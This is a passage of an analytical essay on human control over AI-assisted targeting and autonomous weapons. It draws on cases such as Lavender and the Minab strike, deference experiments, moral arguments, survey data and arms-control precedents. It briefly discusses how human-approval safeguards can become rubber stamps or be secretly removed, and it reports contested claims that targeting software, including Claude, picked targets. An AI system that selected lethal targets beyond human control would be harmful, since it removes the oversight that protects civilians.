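During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in separate incidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. So the crews deferred to the system partly because the organisation had told them to work that way, a cause that an experiment on individual bias would not detect.

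People can also err by rejecting a machine's correct output. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Accidents like these are strong evidence that such failures happen and kill people, but they cannot show how common the failures are, because nobody investigates the attacks that crews rightly stopped.

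The evidence from Gaza is weaker. In April 2024 +972 Magazine reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that the military used software called Lavender to identify suspected militants. According to Responsible Statecraft's summary of the report, Lavender gave every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a Hamas militant. It reportedly marked some 37,000 people, with errors in about 10% of cases, and some officers approved a target in as little as 20 seconds. At that speed, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with about nine working years at half an hour each.

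The Israeli military denied using AI to identify people as terrorists. It said its systems only assist analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that checks took seconds were probably incorrect. Drawing on a later Washington Post investigation, they say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

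The casualties don't prove whether officers judged each target either. The NZ Herald reports, citing a former legal adviser to the military, that in 2014 the military's acceptable ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. In the recent war, according to the Israeli human rights organisation Breaking the Silence, it was about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member. Under a policy like that, an officer could study every target carefully and still approve strikes that kill many civilians. The officers who spoke to +972 had direct knowledge but were anonymous, and the military had an obvious interest in denying what they said. Only the system's records could show how long a typical check took.

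On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school in Minab, Iran. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) says that a UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven, the US targeting software, recommended the site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, summarises Bloomberg's account, in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI.

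Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The US military opened an investigation in March, but the Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). Until it releases them, the public evidence for over-reliance consists of what unnamed officials told reporters.

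Küsters and Conradie (2026) went further in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, writing in April that it was "increasingly certain" that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had identified the school as a target while integrated into Maven. Their support for such a specific claim is thin. They cite a newsletter and a Guardian article whose headline begins "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing".

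David Petraeus, a retired US general, has said he believes a human made the final decision. If so, the strike satisfied a rule requiring human approval. But if the reports about old images are correct, a more attentive officer might have approved it too, because images taken before the building became a school would not show a school. To learn that it was a school, the officer would have needed a recent image or a colleague whose job was to find out who used the building.

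US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). A second program could help if it searches for newer information. But if it draws on the same outdated database, it will probably confirm the mistake, and the approving officer will then see two results in favor of going ahead.

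### Training and interface design

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching on AI and on high-stakes decisions may explain why cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public, but say they cannot prove it. The academy also selects its cadets, who were much better at the task from the start, getting 77% of practice answers right against the public's 52%. Cadets still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, which weakens the case for crediting lessons about AI. More encouragingly, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in training, while the young people in the public sample made almost no distinction.

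The Israeli experiments show that an explanation can make people more willing to act on a machine's recommendation, which is useful if the recommendation is sound but could do harm if it is wrong. Drawing on a 2025 review of research on human–AI collaboration, Kahn and colleagues say that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best made people think critically about the output and verify it independently.

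Holland Michel proposes a similar safeguard for weapons, which would require the user to cross-check other sources to confirm that no civilians are near the target before approving an attack. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, because the interface makes the user think before acting. At Minab, it might have prompted someone to look for a newer image. But much of the support for such designs comes from civilian settings, and an officer with fifty targets to clear could learn to confirm the extra check automatically too.

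### Empty rules or missing conditions

This evidence could mean that rules requiring human approval provide no real control, because people will approve whatever the machine proposes. It could also mean that people can exercise real judgement when they approve a decision, but only under conditions that the rules should spell out.

The experiments suggest that approvers accept wrong recommendations more often in some circumstances than in others. If rules requiring human approval had no effect, the rate would be much the same in all of them. Cadets resisted most of the wrong advice when they could see the aeroplane for themselves. Israeli personnel responded differently depending on where the intelligence came from and how much of it they could see. These people were making judgements, good or bad, so it is false that human approval never adds anything.

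But participants considered each case separately and could see some of the relevant evidence. A rule that relied on these results would have to create similar conditions in a headquarters. It might limit how many targets one officer may approve in a shift, set a minimum time for reviewing a planned strike, and require recent evidence from a source that the software did not use. It would also have to let officers reject a recommendation without damaging their careers.

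Küsters and Conradie doubt that armed forces will accept such conditions. In their view, the United States and Israel already give people formal authority to veto every target, but have organised the work in ways that make real control unlikely. They blame incentives and political pressure more than the technology, and think better structures are possible. Their claims about particular strikes rest largely on press reports, but the conflict they describe is real. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and twenty people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than two thousand. Some of the two thousand presumably did dispensable clerical work, but others were probably checking targets.

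Conditions on time and workload would reduce the speed that makes the software attractive, and a commander in the first days of a war will be tempted to waive them. If commanders can do so whenever the pace increases, the sceptics are right in practice, even though the experiments show that they are wrong in principle. An armed force that says its officers judge every target could support the claim by planting wrong targets in realistic exercises and publishing how many the officers stop. If the officers miss most of them, requiring their approval gives little protection. People would then have to exercise their judgement earlier, by limiting what the system may propose and where, or slow the attacks down.

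## Moral arguments that only a human may decide to kill

An officer who approves targets out of habit may make more mistakes than a good machine would alone. Anyone who still wants a person to decide needs a reason that doesn't depend on accuracy. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) quotes the ICRC's distinction between objections "based on the limits of technology" and those that are "independent of technological capability". Better sensors could keep a weapon from mistaking farmers for soldiers, but they would not satisfy someone who thinks a machine should not kill even the right person. Defenders of that view appeal to the dignity of the target, the need for someone to answer for a wrongful death, and what it takes to make a moral judgement.

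### Dignity

In a 2013 United Nations report, the special rapporteur Christof Heyns asked whether it is "inherently wrong to let autonomous machines decide who and when to kill", even if they obeyed the law and saved lives on average. If it is, he wrote, no degree of technical competence can justify using them. Asaro (2012), in *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems*, had already described a duty not to let a machine start lethal force unless humans have determined that the force is legitimate "in each and every case". The dignity argument runs roughly as follows:

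1. Every person has a worth that anyone who decides to kill them must be able to understand.
2. An autonomous weapon that attacks a person decides to kill that person.
3. A machine cannot understand what a human life is worth.
4. An autonomous weapon that attacks a person therefore wrongs them, even if a soldier could lawfully have shot them.

Hardly anyone claims that today's weapons understand the worth of a life. Human Rights Watch holds that no machine ever could, because machines are not living beings. Readers who think a sufficiently advanced computer might understand it will reject that reason, and for them the objection would no longer apply if engineers built a computer that did.

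The claim that the weapon decides is more doubtful. Wood thinks that machines only execute processes, which leaves the decision with the commander, who understands what a life is worth. But Heyns wanted a human being to decide to use lethal force and thereby take responsibility for each life lost. The commander with the map square can hardly do that for a person he doesn't know is there. So the argument works better without the claim that machines decide. The objection is then that nobody capable of understanding this person's worth ever considered whether to kill them.

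The same objection seems to apply to artillery shells and mines. A shell understands nothing, and its crew often can't see the people it will hit. But someone has judged that enemy fighters are at that spot and chosen to fire at them now. The gunner and a commander who sends an autonomous weapon to search a map square differ in how much they know about their victims, so a small enough square and a short enough search would make them nearly alike. With a mine, nobody considers the victim. Heyns accepts the comparison with mines and says this lack of consideration was one reason states banned them. The 1997 treaty fits his reading, since it covers only mines that explode when a person approaches or touches them. But the campaign for the treaty focused mostly on civilians maimed by mines, so the treaty is weak evidence that governments accepted the argument from dignity.

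In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Amanda Sharkey (2018) reviews several critics who think the word "dignity" adds too little to the argument against autonomous weapons. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher complains that people use it to express an emotional reaction, or as another name for morality as a whole. He would reserve it for a few individual rights, such as the right not to suffer severe humiliation. He agrees that autonomous weapons could violate the dignity of civilians who live in dread of them, but remotely piloted drones can cause the same dread. Another critic, Adam Saxton, points out that war generally compromises human dignity, whatever the weapon.

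These critics show that autonomous weapons are not the only threat to dignity, but not whether they add a further one. Heyns says they do, because the target becomes "an object that has to be destroyed" and cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity. This harm is specific, but people under a high-altitude bomber already suffer it, so it distinguishes autonomous weapons only from weapons whose users can see whom they are about to kill.

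The objection that people care more about surviving than about what kills them is strong for civilians. A villager who could choose between a careful machine and a frightened nineteen-year-old with a rifle might well choose the machine. An enemy fighter has no such reason to prefer the machine, since a more accurate weapon is more likely to kill him. The dignity argument is therefore strongest for the people a weapon is meant to kill. Birnbacher disagrees, arguing that soldiers know what war involves and may have had the chance to opt out. However, many conscripts had no such chance.

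If the argument succeeds, it supports a fixed rule for human targets, close to the one the ICRC has proposed. The argument gives no reason to worry about a gun that shoots down missiles. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite a description of such defences as systems that "sense and react to military objects", and find them hardly problematic. Tanks are harder to classify, because a tank is a military object with three or four people inside, and their lives are worth as much as those of soldiers on foot. A rule that protected only people in the open would need some other justification, such as the difficulty of recognising who has surrendered.

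### Responsibility

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of the responsibility argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). In outline:

1. A way of killing in war is permissible only if someone can fairly answer for the wrongful deaths it causes.
2. When an autonomous weapon wrongly kills someone, the only candidates are the people who made it, the commander who used it and the machine.
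3. None of them can fairly answer for the death.
4. Using such weapons is therefore impermissible.

Sparrow argues that the makers are not responsible if they warned the buyer that the machine might go wrong, and that the commander is not responsible because the machine chose the victim. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. In his United Nations report, Heyns finds similar problems in the law. A commander is criminally responsible for a subordinate's crime only if he knew or should have known about it beforehand and failed to act, and Heyns wondered whether commanders would understand a robot's programming well enough to be held liable. Courts had hardly tested product liability for robots. Victims would also have to sue in a foreign country, often without the money to do so.

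Johannes Himmelreich replies, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), that the argument wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether their weapons cause harm. His reply seems right in many cases. Suppose tests show that a weapon mistakes one delivery van in fifty for a military truck, and a commander who has read the results sends it to hunt along a road to a market. We can blame that commander for the deaths without asking whether he understands the software. He took an unjustifiable risk with other people's lives, much as he would have by shelling the road.

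It is harder to find someone to blame if the tests were thorough, the commander was careful and the weapon failed in a way that nobody foresaw. But ordinary weapons fail like this too. If a fin jams on a guided bomb and the bomb lands on a house, investigators may find that everyone did their job properly, yet few people would conclude that guided bombs are impermissible. So the demand that someone must answer for every wrongful death is too strong. A more reasonable demand is that whenever people have designed, tested or used a weapon badly, others can find this out and hold them to account.

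Heyns lists several ways the law could help. States could assign responsibility before they use a weapon, divide it among the people involved, or accept more of it themselves. They could also fit recorders and review the footage after every lethal use, regardless of who died. The recorders seem the most valuable because they would help investigators establish who did what. Naming someone in advance ensures there is someone to punish, but punishing that person is unfair if they could not have known about the fault.

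A court could convict an officer who had twenty seconds to approve a target and a single recommendation on the screen, even though the officer may have had little chance of preventing the mistake. Requiring human approval therefore doesn't by itself close the gap in responsibility, and can hide it. The responsibility argument leads to a condition that weapons and armies can meet, through predictable behaviour, honest testing, good records and informed commanders. The condition also applies to weapons aimed at objects, since a Harpy that dives on a radar may kill a family driving past. Technical progress could make the condition easier or harder to meet. A weapon that makes fewer mistakes but that nobody can explain may be harder to investigate than a cruder one.

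### Acting for the right reasons

Imagine two soldiers who each shoot an enemy fighter. One does it to protect his unit and the other because he hates the fighter's ethnic group. Both shots are lawful, but most of us think worse of the second soldier. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser build on this kind of difference in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015):

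1. A decision to kill is morally sound only if whoever takes it acts for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for the right reasons.
3. A machine's decision to kill is therefore morally deficient, even if a good person would have made the same one.

The example supports the first premise for people, but it's less clear what follows for machines. A machine that has no good reasons has no hatred either, and many people would rather face it than the second soldier. The people who built and launched it may also have had good reasons. Purves and his colleagues conclude only that the decision is deficient in at least one respect, so other considerations, such as saved lives, could outweigh the defect. Their argument gives a reason against autonomous weapons that would remain however accurate the weapons became, but it doesn't establish a fixed rule against them.

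They also argue that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules. Asaro makes a related point about the law. The ICRC's guidance on when a civilian becomes a lawful target, for example, asks whether the person's acts are harmful enough, cause the harm directly and are meant to help one side against the other. Sharkey argues that programmers cannot easily turn guidelines like the ICRC's into unambiguous rules, and that a person could recognise insurgents burying their dead, or children forced to carry rifles, in a way that a robot could not. This objection is weaker now, because modern systems learn from examples and don't need a complete set of rules. Testing can show how reliably they would interpret a funeral or a frightened child, so better technology could meet this condition.

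### The freedom not to shoot

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, look for an argument that would hold even if machines followed the law better than soldiers do. They set aside accuracy and responsibility, and start with a story from the Spanish Civil War that the philosopher Michael Walzer made famous. George Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have fired, but he didn't, partly because a man holding up his trousers seemed to him a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist".

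The argument that they draw from such cases has four steps:

1. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack lawful targets but never oblige them to.
2. The freedom to hold fire anyway is part of human dignity, both for the soldier who has it and for the target who can hope that the soldier will use it.
3. An autonomous weapon without meaningful human control removes this freedom and applies force to the full extent that the law allows.
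4. There is therefore a strong reason against using such weapons, even if they comply with the law better than people do.

They use "meaningful human control" to mean that a person in or on the loop can intervene in the targeting decision during the engagement. They emphasize choice rather than compassion because soldiers' emotions also include anger and cruelty, which lead to crimes. It doesn't matter to them whether a soldier spares someone out of pity, on principle or on a whim.

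Shany and Shereshevsky accept that other considerations could override their argument, particularly if autonomous weapons dramatically outperformed people and considerably reduced suffering. They add that the argument would weaken if engineers built weapons that held back as people sometimes do, although such restraint would itself be scripted. They conclude that a state may use these weapons, if at all, only after making a strong case that better compliance with the law would compensate for the loss to humanity and dignity. They say the natural place to make that case is the legal review that states carry out on new weapons.

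The first step is sound as a claim about the laws of war, but armies have their own rules and can punish a soldier who refuses a lawful order to fire. In practice, much of the freedom belongs to commanders, and a commander who launches an autonomous weapon was free not to launch it. Shany and Shereshevsky can reply that the commander no longer has this freedom when a particular man appears holding his trousers. That is true, but it is also true of a commander who has fired a long-range missile from a ship.

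Shany and Shereshevsky's appeal to the target's hope is less convincing. Suppose a weapon spared one lawful target in twenty at random. Everyone it found would have a real chance of living, and to the target, that chance would be much like the chance of being spared on a human's whim. Shany and Shereshevsky would presumably still object, in which case a human's choice must matter to them apart from any hope it gives the target.

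A larger difficulty is that they ask only for the formal ability to choose. They explicitly exclude software that recommends targets from their argument, because an officer who defers to it could still refuse. They compare such officers to soldiers who commit crimes under heavy pressure, whom courts still hold responsible. But Orwell held his fire because of something he saw. An officer who approves a name and coordinates in twenty seconds is as free to refuse as Orwell was, but sees nothing that might move him to do so. If mercy is worth protecting, the person with the power to refuse also needs a view of the target and enough time to look.

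Shany and Shereshevsky concede that no rule of IHL explicitly requires this kind of control. They find more support in human rights law. In 2019, when Shany was a member, the UN Human Rights Committee stated that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life, which it left unanswered. IHL usually takes priority in combat because it is more specific. But they argue that IHL does not address how autonomous weapons affect dignity, so human rights law could govern this point, as some scholars say it does for data protection in wartime. Shany and Shereshevsky are unsure that states will agree, and would prefer new rules written for these weapons.

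*Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as their targets, because killing becomes an authorised routine. Heyns similarly feared that weapons built to meet the legal minimum would never exceed it. These are partly predictions about how armies would behave, so evidence could count for or against them.

### If the machine makes fewer mistakes

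The roboticist Ronald Arkin draws the opposite conclusion from soldiers' emotions. As Amoroso and Tamburrini recount, he was troubled by how often people break the laws of war, and blamed fear, anger, frustration and the instinct for self-preservation. A robot has none of these, so it could move closer to an unidentified person and wait for them to shoot first, while a frightened soldier might fire at once. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack the law forbids. Heyns notes in his United Nations report that if such machines did better than people, there might be an obligation to use them, just as some human rights groups have argued that armies with precision bombs should use them instead of less precise ones.

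An example with invented numbers shows how far this reasoning goes. An army will encounter 800 enemy fighters, all lawful targets, and 200 civilians. Human crews mistakenly attack 5% of the civilians and spare 3% of the fighters for reasons like Orwell's. A machine mistakenly attacks only 2% of the civilians but never spares a fighter. In a third arrangement, the machine proposes targets and a person with a veto stops half of its mistaken attacks and spares 3% of the fighters. Every attack kills one person.

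| Who decides | Civilians killed | Fighters killed | Fighters spared | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human crews | 10 | 776 | 24 | 786 |
| Machine alone | 4 | 800 | 0 | 804 |
| Machine proposes, person can veto | 2 | 776 | 24 | 778 |

Six fewer civilians die with the machine than with human crews. Anyone who holds, with Heyns, that no benefit could justify a machine's killing a person must accept those six additional deaths. The lower death toll doesn't refute the dignity argument, but that argument would be hard to explain to the six families. The machine's failure to act for the right reasons is still a defect, but it must be weighed against six lives.

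The responsibility argument is weaker. The commander in the example knows that the machine will mistakenly attack about one civilian in fifty, and we can ask him to justify accepting that rate. He could not know beforehand who the four victims would be, but an artillery commander couldn't know who his victims would be either.

The freedom not to shoot still matters because 24 fighters live only if a person decides. The machine obeys the law better but kills more people overall. Some of the 24 may go on to kill others if they are spared. Shany and Shereshevsky don't say how large an improvement would be enough, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the lives of six civilians outweigh those of 24 fighters. If engineers taught the machine to spare the same 24, most of this objection would disappear.

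The bottom row suggests that the argument from outcomes often rests on the wrong comparison. In this example, taking people out of the decision altogether leads to two more civilian deaths. Taking them out would save lives only where adding a person makes the result worse, perhaps because checking takes too long or because people overrule the machine when it is right. If the person approves everything out of habit, the bottom row becomes the same as the middle one.

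A full count would also include effects beyond the single attack. Noel Sharkey, another roboticist, doubted that foreseeable robots would apply the law better than people, and warned that autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start. Halving the civilian deaths in each war saves nobody if the number of wars doubles. Nobody can reliably estimate that risk, or the chance that governments would abuse such weapons, but leaving both out treats them as zero. Shany and Shereshevsky take no position on whether machines outperform soldiers. Arkin's argument remains conditional until someone measures the performance of both in comparable situations.

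### What people in nine countries think

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 adults about military AI, 1,000 in each of nine countries. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey online between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". Respondents also rated, on a similar scale, how far they agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. The table gives the average answers.

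| Country | AI analyses satellite images | AI defence system destroys enemy units by itself | Machines should never decide life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
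| China | 5.50 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous defence system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom. Respondents everywhere agreed much more strongly that machines should never decide life and death without human control. These answers can be consistent, because the question described a defensive system and "enemy units", which could mean vehicles, and some people may think that whoever switches the system on controls it. Jungherr and colleagues expect that a question about an offensive weapon would bring out more principled opposition.

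People who thought AI benefits society rated the six uses much more favourably overall, and more hawkish people rated them somewhat more favourably. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to this combined score. It did lower ratings of the autonomous defence system, but people's general view of AI's benefits mattered about four times as much. This suggests that many people judge AI as a whole when they answer questions about weapons.

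The averages probably overstate support a little, because people with stronger moral objections were more likely to give no rating. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. Differences between countries are also approximate, because the combined scale didn't work in quite the same way everywhere. The survey left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of these weapons or of the wars in which armies use them.

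Public opinion can show a government which weapons it would struggle to defend to voters. It may also have some legal weight, because the Martens clause, a provision of the laws of war more than a century old, refers to "the dictates of the public conscience", though lawyers dispute what follows from it. But a majority can be wrong about whether a way of killing is permissible, and the people most likely to be killed by these weapons were mostly not among those Ipsos surveyed. Ipsos also did not ask whether people would change their minds about a machine that killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. An experiment that varied the error rates could show how many people would object even if machines killed fewer civilians, and how many object because they expect machines to make more mistakes.

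## Why a rule might allow no exceptions

People who object to autonomous weapons only because they expect mistakes may still want a rule with no exceptions. They can accept that a machine would sometimes do better than a soldier, yet doubt that armed forces would recognise those occasions. Legal theorists have long discussed this kind of doubt about everyday rules, such as speed limits and bans on dogs in restaurants.

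### Rules and standards

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow compares a rule, such as a law against driving faster than 55 miles an hour, with a standard, such as a law against driving at an excessive speed. For Kaplow, the two differ in when the law's content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone drives. Under a standard, drivers have to guess what a court would call excessive, and the court decides afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write but less to follow and enforce, so it is worth the extra work when the same situation comes up often.

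The timing matters more for weapons than for cars. A commander required to keep "context-appropriate" control has to guess what that means before the attack, and an investigator may disagree after people have died. But Kaplow's argument applies to detailed rules as well as simple ones. A speed limit that drops to 45 in the rain is still a rule, because lawmakers chose both numbers in advance. A government could likewise ban autonomous attacks in towns and permit them against missiles at sea, leaving commanders little to decide for themselves in either case.

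Frederick Schauer (1991), in *Playing by the Rules*, asks why anyone should follow a rule when it gives the wrong answer. A restaurant bans dogs so that they won't disturb the diners. The ban keeps out a quiet dog and does nothing about a screaming child. Any rule that generalises will get some cases wrong like this. A waiter who lets in each dog that looks quiet is acting on the rule's purpose instead of following the rule. Schauer accepts that the waiter may get a better result with a particular dog, but waiters who judge for themselves may do worse over a year than if they had obeyed the rule. Schauer also sees rules as a way of allocating power, since a ban leaves the decision with the owner instead of the waiter.

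### A small model

Suppose an army must choose between a rule that people always decide and a policy that lets commanders delegate an attack to a machine when they think it will do better. Delegation is truly better in a share *p* of cases, where it brings a gain *g*. Commanders spot these cases with probability *t*. In the other cases a person should decide, but commanders wrongly delegate a share *f* of them, and each such mistake causes a loss *l*. Per case, the policy gains *ptg* and loses (1 − *p*)*fl* compared with the rule. The rule wins when

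(1 − *p*)*fl* > *ptg*

If *p* is 0.1, *t* is 0.9, *g* is 10 and *l* is 20, the right-hand side is 0.9 and the left-hand side is 18*f*, so the two policies break even when *f* is 0.05. The table shows what happens over 1,000 attacks.

| Share wrongly delegated (*f*) | Wrong delegations | Total loss | Total gain | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 360 | 900 | Case-by-case judgement, by 540 |
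| 5% | 45 | 900 | 900 | Neither |
| 10% | 90 | 1,800 | 900 | The rule, by 900 |

At the break-even point, the commanders choose correctly in 945 of the 1,000 cases, while following the rule would be correct in 900. The commanders still do no better overall, because most of their mistakes are twice as bad as a missed opportunity. An army could therefore show that its officers are right in most of the cases where they depart from the rule, and still be wrong to rely on their judgement.

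The result depends heavily on how good the machines are. If delegation were better in half of all cases, the rule would be better only if commanders wrongly delegated more than 45% of the other half.

Nobody has measured *f* for commanders. The nearest figure may be the estimated 8.3% of wrong recommendations that the West Point cadets followed, but misjudging an aeroplane on a machine's advice is a different mistake from sending a weapon to the wrong place. The model also holds *f* constant, though it probably rises in wartime, when officers are tired and under pressure to get results quickly.

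The model also leaves out other things. Commanders may break the rule whenever it becomes inconvenient. Many losses may happen at once, because one software fault can affect every weapon that runs the software. An army that never allows delegation also collects less evidence about whether *p* has grown. The model includes only two policies, although an army could allow delegation just where *p* is close to 1, as it may be for missiles at sea. Objections based on dignity and responsibility can't be expressed as gains and losses of this kind.

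### Inspectors, rivals and small steps

The model also includes no other countries. A limit between enemies works better if outsiders can tell when someone has crossed it. Two honest inspectors could visit the same drone squadron and disagree about whether its human control was "appropriate". If the rule instead required a person to choose each human target, they would only have to check whether a person had done so.

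Inspectors may have no way to tell whether a drone waits for human approval before it attacks. A drone that waits can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a technician could remove the approval step after the inspectors leave. Tamper-proof records of each approval would help, but few armies would show them to outsiders during a war. A strict rule makes clear what counts as a violation, but it doesn't make violations easy to detect. That clarity is most useful after an incident, when investigators at least know what to look for.

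Rivals also have to guess what the other side will do. Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that enemies can settle on "no gas" without talking to each other, whereas "some gas" requires them to work out how much, where and against whom. "No machine picks out a person" is just as simple. But a simple limit won't hold if either side expects a large advantage from crossing it, and with software each side may suspect that the other has already crossed it. Brianna Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* quotes a January 2026 Pentagon memorandum: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A government that thinks like this will treat a rival's restraint as temporary.

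One argument for a rule without exceptions is that a country's own officials may gradually widen any exception they allow. An army that lets machines fire at missiles may next let them fire at drones, then at the truck that launched the drones, and then at the crew. Each step looks much like the one before, so officials can defend it in the same words. A flat prohibition gives them a clear place to stop. This widening isn't inevitable, though, since navies have used Phalanx for more than forty years without concluding that machines may select people as targets. A strict rule can also weaken while its wording stays the same, as Roff and Moyes feared would happen with the word "attack".

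### Lasers, mines and nuclear launch

In 1995 states agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The ban has no exceptions for emergencies and has lasted without inspectors, but it is narrow. It covers only lasers with permanent blinding as a combat function, and it explicitly excludes blinding as a side effect of lawful uses, such as attacking an enemy's optical equipment. Other lasers fall under a standard, which requires states to take all feasible precautions against causing permanent blindness.

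States have kept to the ban on blinding lasers, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a narrow prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. But blinding lasers could do little that other weapons couldn't, so the ban shows that states can keep to a fixed limit when they give up little by obeying it. They would give up more with autonomous weapons, which could offer speed and the ability to keep fighting when an enemy jams the radio link.

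The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines banned a weapon that armies wanted. Members promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer such mines under any circumstances, and they cannot join with reservations. More than 160 states joined, and members destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, several of Russia's neighbours decided they needed mines again. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends. In July 2025 it announced it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for.

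The five states that left the mine ban treaty had to do so openly, after votes in parliament and six months' notice. Under a duty to use mines "appropriately", a defence ministry could have reached the same result quickly and without telling anyone. But the treaty offered them no option between full compliance and withdrawal. An older agreement, which still binds all five, requires armies to keep long-lasting anti-personnel mines in marked, fenced and monitored areas. An exception for fenced minefields along a border might have kept some of them in the treaty, though it would also have given every other member a reason to keep its mines.

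A fixed rule is easiest to justify for nuclear launch. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the model, raising *l* alone from 20 to 100,000 lowers the break-even *f* to one in 100,000. No government could show that its officers were that reliable. Perimeter was a Soviet system for retaliating after a first strike had killed the country's leaders. Even its designers left the last step to officers in a bunker, as David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009).

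The Lima statement is not legally binding and provides for no inspections. It covers the decision to launch but not the systems that warn of an attack. A president with ten minutes to decide and only one warning display to rely on could approve a launch much as a tired officer approves a target. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a computer's report of incoming American missiles was a false alarm, partly because it showed only five. He could make that judgment because he had something to compare the report with.

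By one American account, Donald Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included this agreement. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control".

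"Involved" could mean almost anything, so the principle is less strict than "always" makes it sound. Even a Harpy attack involves people, since somebody launches the munition. Both governments can therefore repeat the principle without committing to human approval for any particular kind of attack, which makes it a weak guide to what either army will do.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can also set limits by refusing to sell their products for certain uses. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin sets out this history in the Northern District of California's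 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude and allow it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, emailed Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

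Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later noted that using the act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it.

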